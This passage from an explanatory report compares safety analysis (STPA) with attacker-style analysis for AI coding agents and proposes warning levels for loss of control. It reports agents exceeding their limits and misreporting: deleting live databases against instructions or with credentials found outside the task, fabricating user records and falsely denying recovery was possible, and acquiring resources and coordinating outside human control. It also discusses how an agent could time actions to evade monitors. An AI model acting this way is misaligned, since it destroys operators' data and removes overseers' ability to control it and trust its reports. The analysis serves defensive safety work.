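| Have the engineer confirm large deletions | STPA | Works if the engineer reads the request | Works only if the database, not the agent, describes the deletion |
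| Keep deleted records recoverable for a week | Both | Works | Works if the agent can't shorten the week |
| Put the backup where the agent can't reach it | Both | Works | Works |
| Record commands in a log the agent can't change | Attack analysis | Helps to explain the mistake | Exposes a false account |
| Search other systems for changes the agent made | Attack analysis | Usually finds little | May find further damage |

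The PocketOS deletion, cited earlier as an example of insider harm without intent, shows why investigators need both columns. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Botcrawl, it ran into a credential problem in the test system, searched files outside its task, found an access token for the company's cloud provider and used it to delete the wrong storage volume. An investigator who treated this as an attack would classify the steps as Discovery, Credential Access and Impact.

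The company's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. Access tokens also carried broad permissions. An STPA team could have found all of these weaknesses before the agent ran. An attack analyst should have found them too, but only after deciding that a helpful coding tool was worth modelling as an attacker.

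The speed of a deletion also limits the possible remedies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion on 24 April 2026 took nine seconds. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which is 200 times as long. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged deletion, by Claude Code. No reviewer could intervene in time, so the operator has to block such commands beforehand or make them reversible.

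### The case against assuming an adversary

Critics of the adversary assumption can first point to how often problems arise without adversarial intent. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events Google DeepMind flagged in a million coding tasks did not stem from such intent, and that many came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. METR's evidence on agents' goals also supports this. If most harm starts this way, a security team that spends its time on scheming models is working on the smaller problem.

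Rare events are also hard to detect without many false alarms. If one task in 10,000 is deliberately harmful, a million tasks will include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 99 harmful tasks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop looking closely, a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues include among their causes.

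Talking about attackers also encourages people to see intent where the evidence doesn't establish it. Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls the agent "rogue" for what may have been a wrong guess. Live Science's headline says the agent "confesses", but a model's apology is weak evidence of why it acted, because models can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

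The same problem affects expert analysis. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) concludes that the assistant saw that people would intervene and tried to prevent it. That is possible, and the fake records are evidence for it. But the assistant could also have made the false statement about recovery because it didn't know how the backups worked, and it might have invented the users while trying to make a broken application run. A company that accepts the first explanation too quickly may replace the model but give the next one the same permissions.

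Finally, defences against a schemer have drawbacks besides expense. Extra approvals slow useful work, and stopping an agent can do harm. Carlucci and colleagues count shutting down an agent that is working normally as an unsafe control action. If the agent has deleted the old version of something but not yet written the new one, the shutdown leaves the system broken. A false alarm may also make staff slower to act on the next alarm.

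### The reply, and where it fails

Defenders of the adversary assumption answer that harm depends on severity as well as frequency. A mistake gets past several safeguards only by chance, whereas an adversary can look for a moment when they are weak. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, a random mistake gets past all three one time in a million. An agent that can tell when each one is failing may wait until all three fail at once, so the one-in-a-million figure could understate the risk. Counts of flagged events can't settle the matter, because they leave out any deliberate act that the monitor missed.

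Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method called FRAM, which traces how small, ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They acknowledge that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best, and that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA is less vulnerable to this problem because it already assumes the worst circumstances when defining hazards, but its list of causes doesn't show how an intelligent attacker would combine them.

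Defenders add that precautions against a hostile agent also stop accidents, and there is some evidence for this. DeepMind's monitoring belongs to a programme that treats agents as potential insider threats, but Shah and Flynn say the research also helped build Gemini Spark's live monitor, which lets Google respond to unintentional data deletion. The backup that the agent can't reach would have saved the company in the example, whatever the agent's motive.

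But that holds mainly for defences that limit what an agent can do. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent would not flag an agent that wrongly believes it is cleaning up a test copy. A log that nobody can alter won't restore the deleted records. Some defences may cause accidents. An operator that distrusts its agent might withhold a description of its systems, and an agent that doesn't know which database is live is more likely to delete the wrong one.

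The claim about severity also has limits. An accident can be as hard to reverse as an attack if the operator depends on the agent. One hazard in the coding agent study is a system that the company can't safely shut down or return to an earlier state, which can happen without hostile intent. Since nobody knows how often deliberate acts occur, the possibility of a very bad one could also justify almost any expense.

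A team would do best to run STPA first, because it covers the common causes and produces a diagram of everyone who can intervene. The team should then consider whether each safeguard would still work if the agent were trying to defeat it. In the database example, this would show that the engineer's confirmation depends on an honest description of the deletion. Having the database write the description takes little work. Defences that take more work, such as a second person's approval, make sense only for deletions that the company couldn't undo.

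### Watching for warning signs

STPA and attack analysis both describe what could happen in a particular system, but neither helps an operator or a government tell when the danger is growing across many systems. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a way to do this, which they borrowed from the intelligence services. During the Cold War, those services listed the signs that would precede an attack, such as troop movements, and watched for them.

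The method, called indications and warning, separates two things. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to look for. An indication is evidence that it has occurred. The think tank proposes seven indicators of lost control:

- scheming, the hidden pursuit of goals the operator would reject
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get round human control
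- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that gave the right results in training but isn't the intended one
- drift, a gradual weakening of safe behaviour

Goal misgeneralisation does not require hostility. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

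Observers combine the indications into a warning level.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
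| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is harm on a large scale |

Such a scale could help organisations that see only some of the warning signs. By the end of June, OpenAI's agents had taken resources without authorisation and coordinated outside human control, though staff hadn't recognised where this might lead. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, so the system would have met that threshold two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

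However, the agents were in training and evaluation runs, and the scale puts indications from controlled tests at Level 1. OpenAI's staff could have defended either level. The scale would be more useful if the level depended on whether an agent had affected anything outside its test, because a test that reaches the internet is no longer controlled.

The levels also depend on judgements about intent. The American military defines an indicator as information about "the intention or capability of an adversary". The think tank's own definition mentions only the behaviour of AI systems, but two of its indicators, scheming and deception, imply intention. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the behaviour in the Replit case to deception, self-preservation and scheming. With these three indicators, as well as concealment and a deleted database, the incident meets every Level 4 condition in the table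 except that incidents be widespread. The wording leaves unclear whether a case must meet all the conditions. If the assistant was only confused, the same deletion is an isolated incident at Level 2.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and acknowledge three limits. Control may fail in ways that nobody has listed, systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and AI may act faster than people can respond. A warning level can't stop a nine-second deletion, though it could prompt operators to separate their backups before the next one. The proposal doesn't yet attach responses to the levels, so operators would have to agree on those themselves.

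Observers could make the levels less dependent on intent by recording actions first and interpretations separately. In the Replit case, they would record that the assistant deleted the data, created false records and gave wrong information about recovery. Analysts could then count similar cases across many companies even if they disagreed about what the assistant was trying to do.
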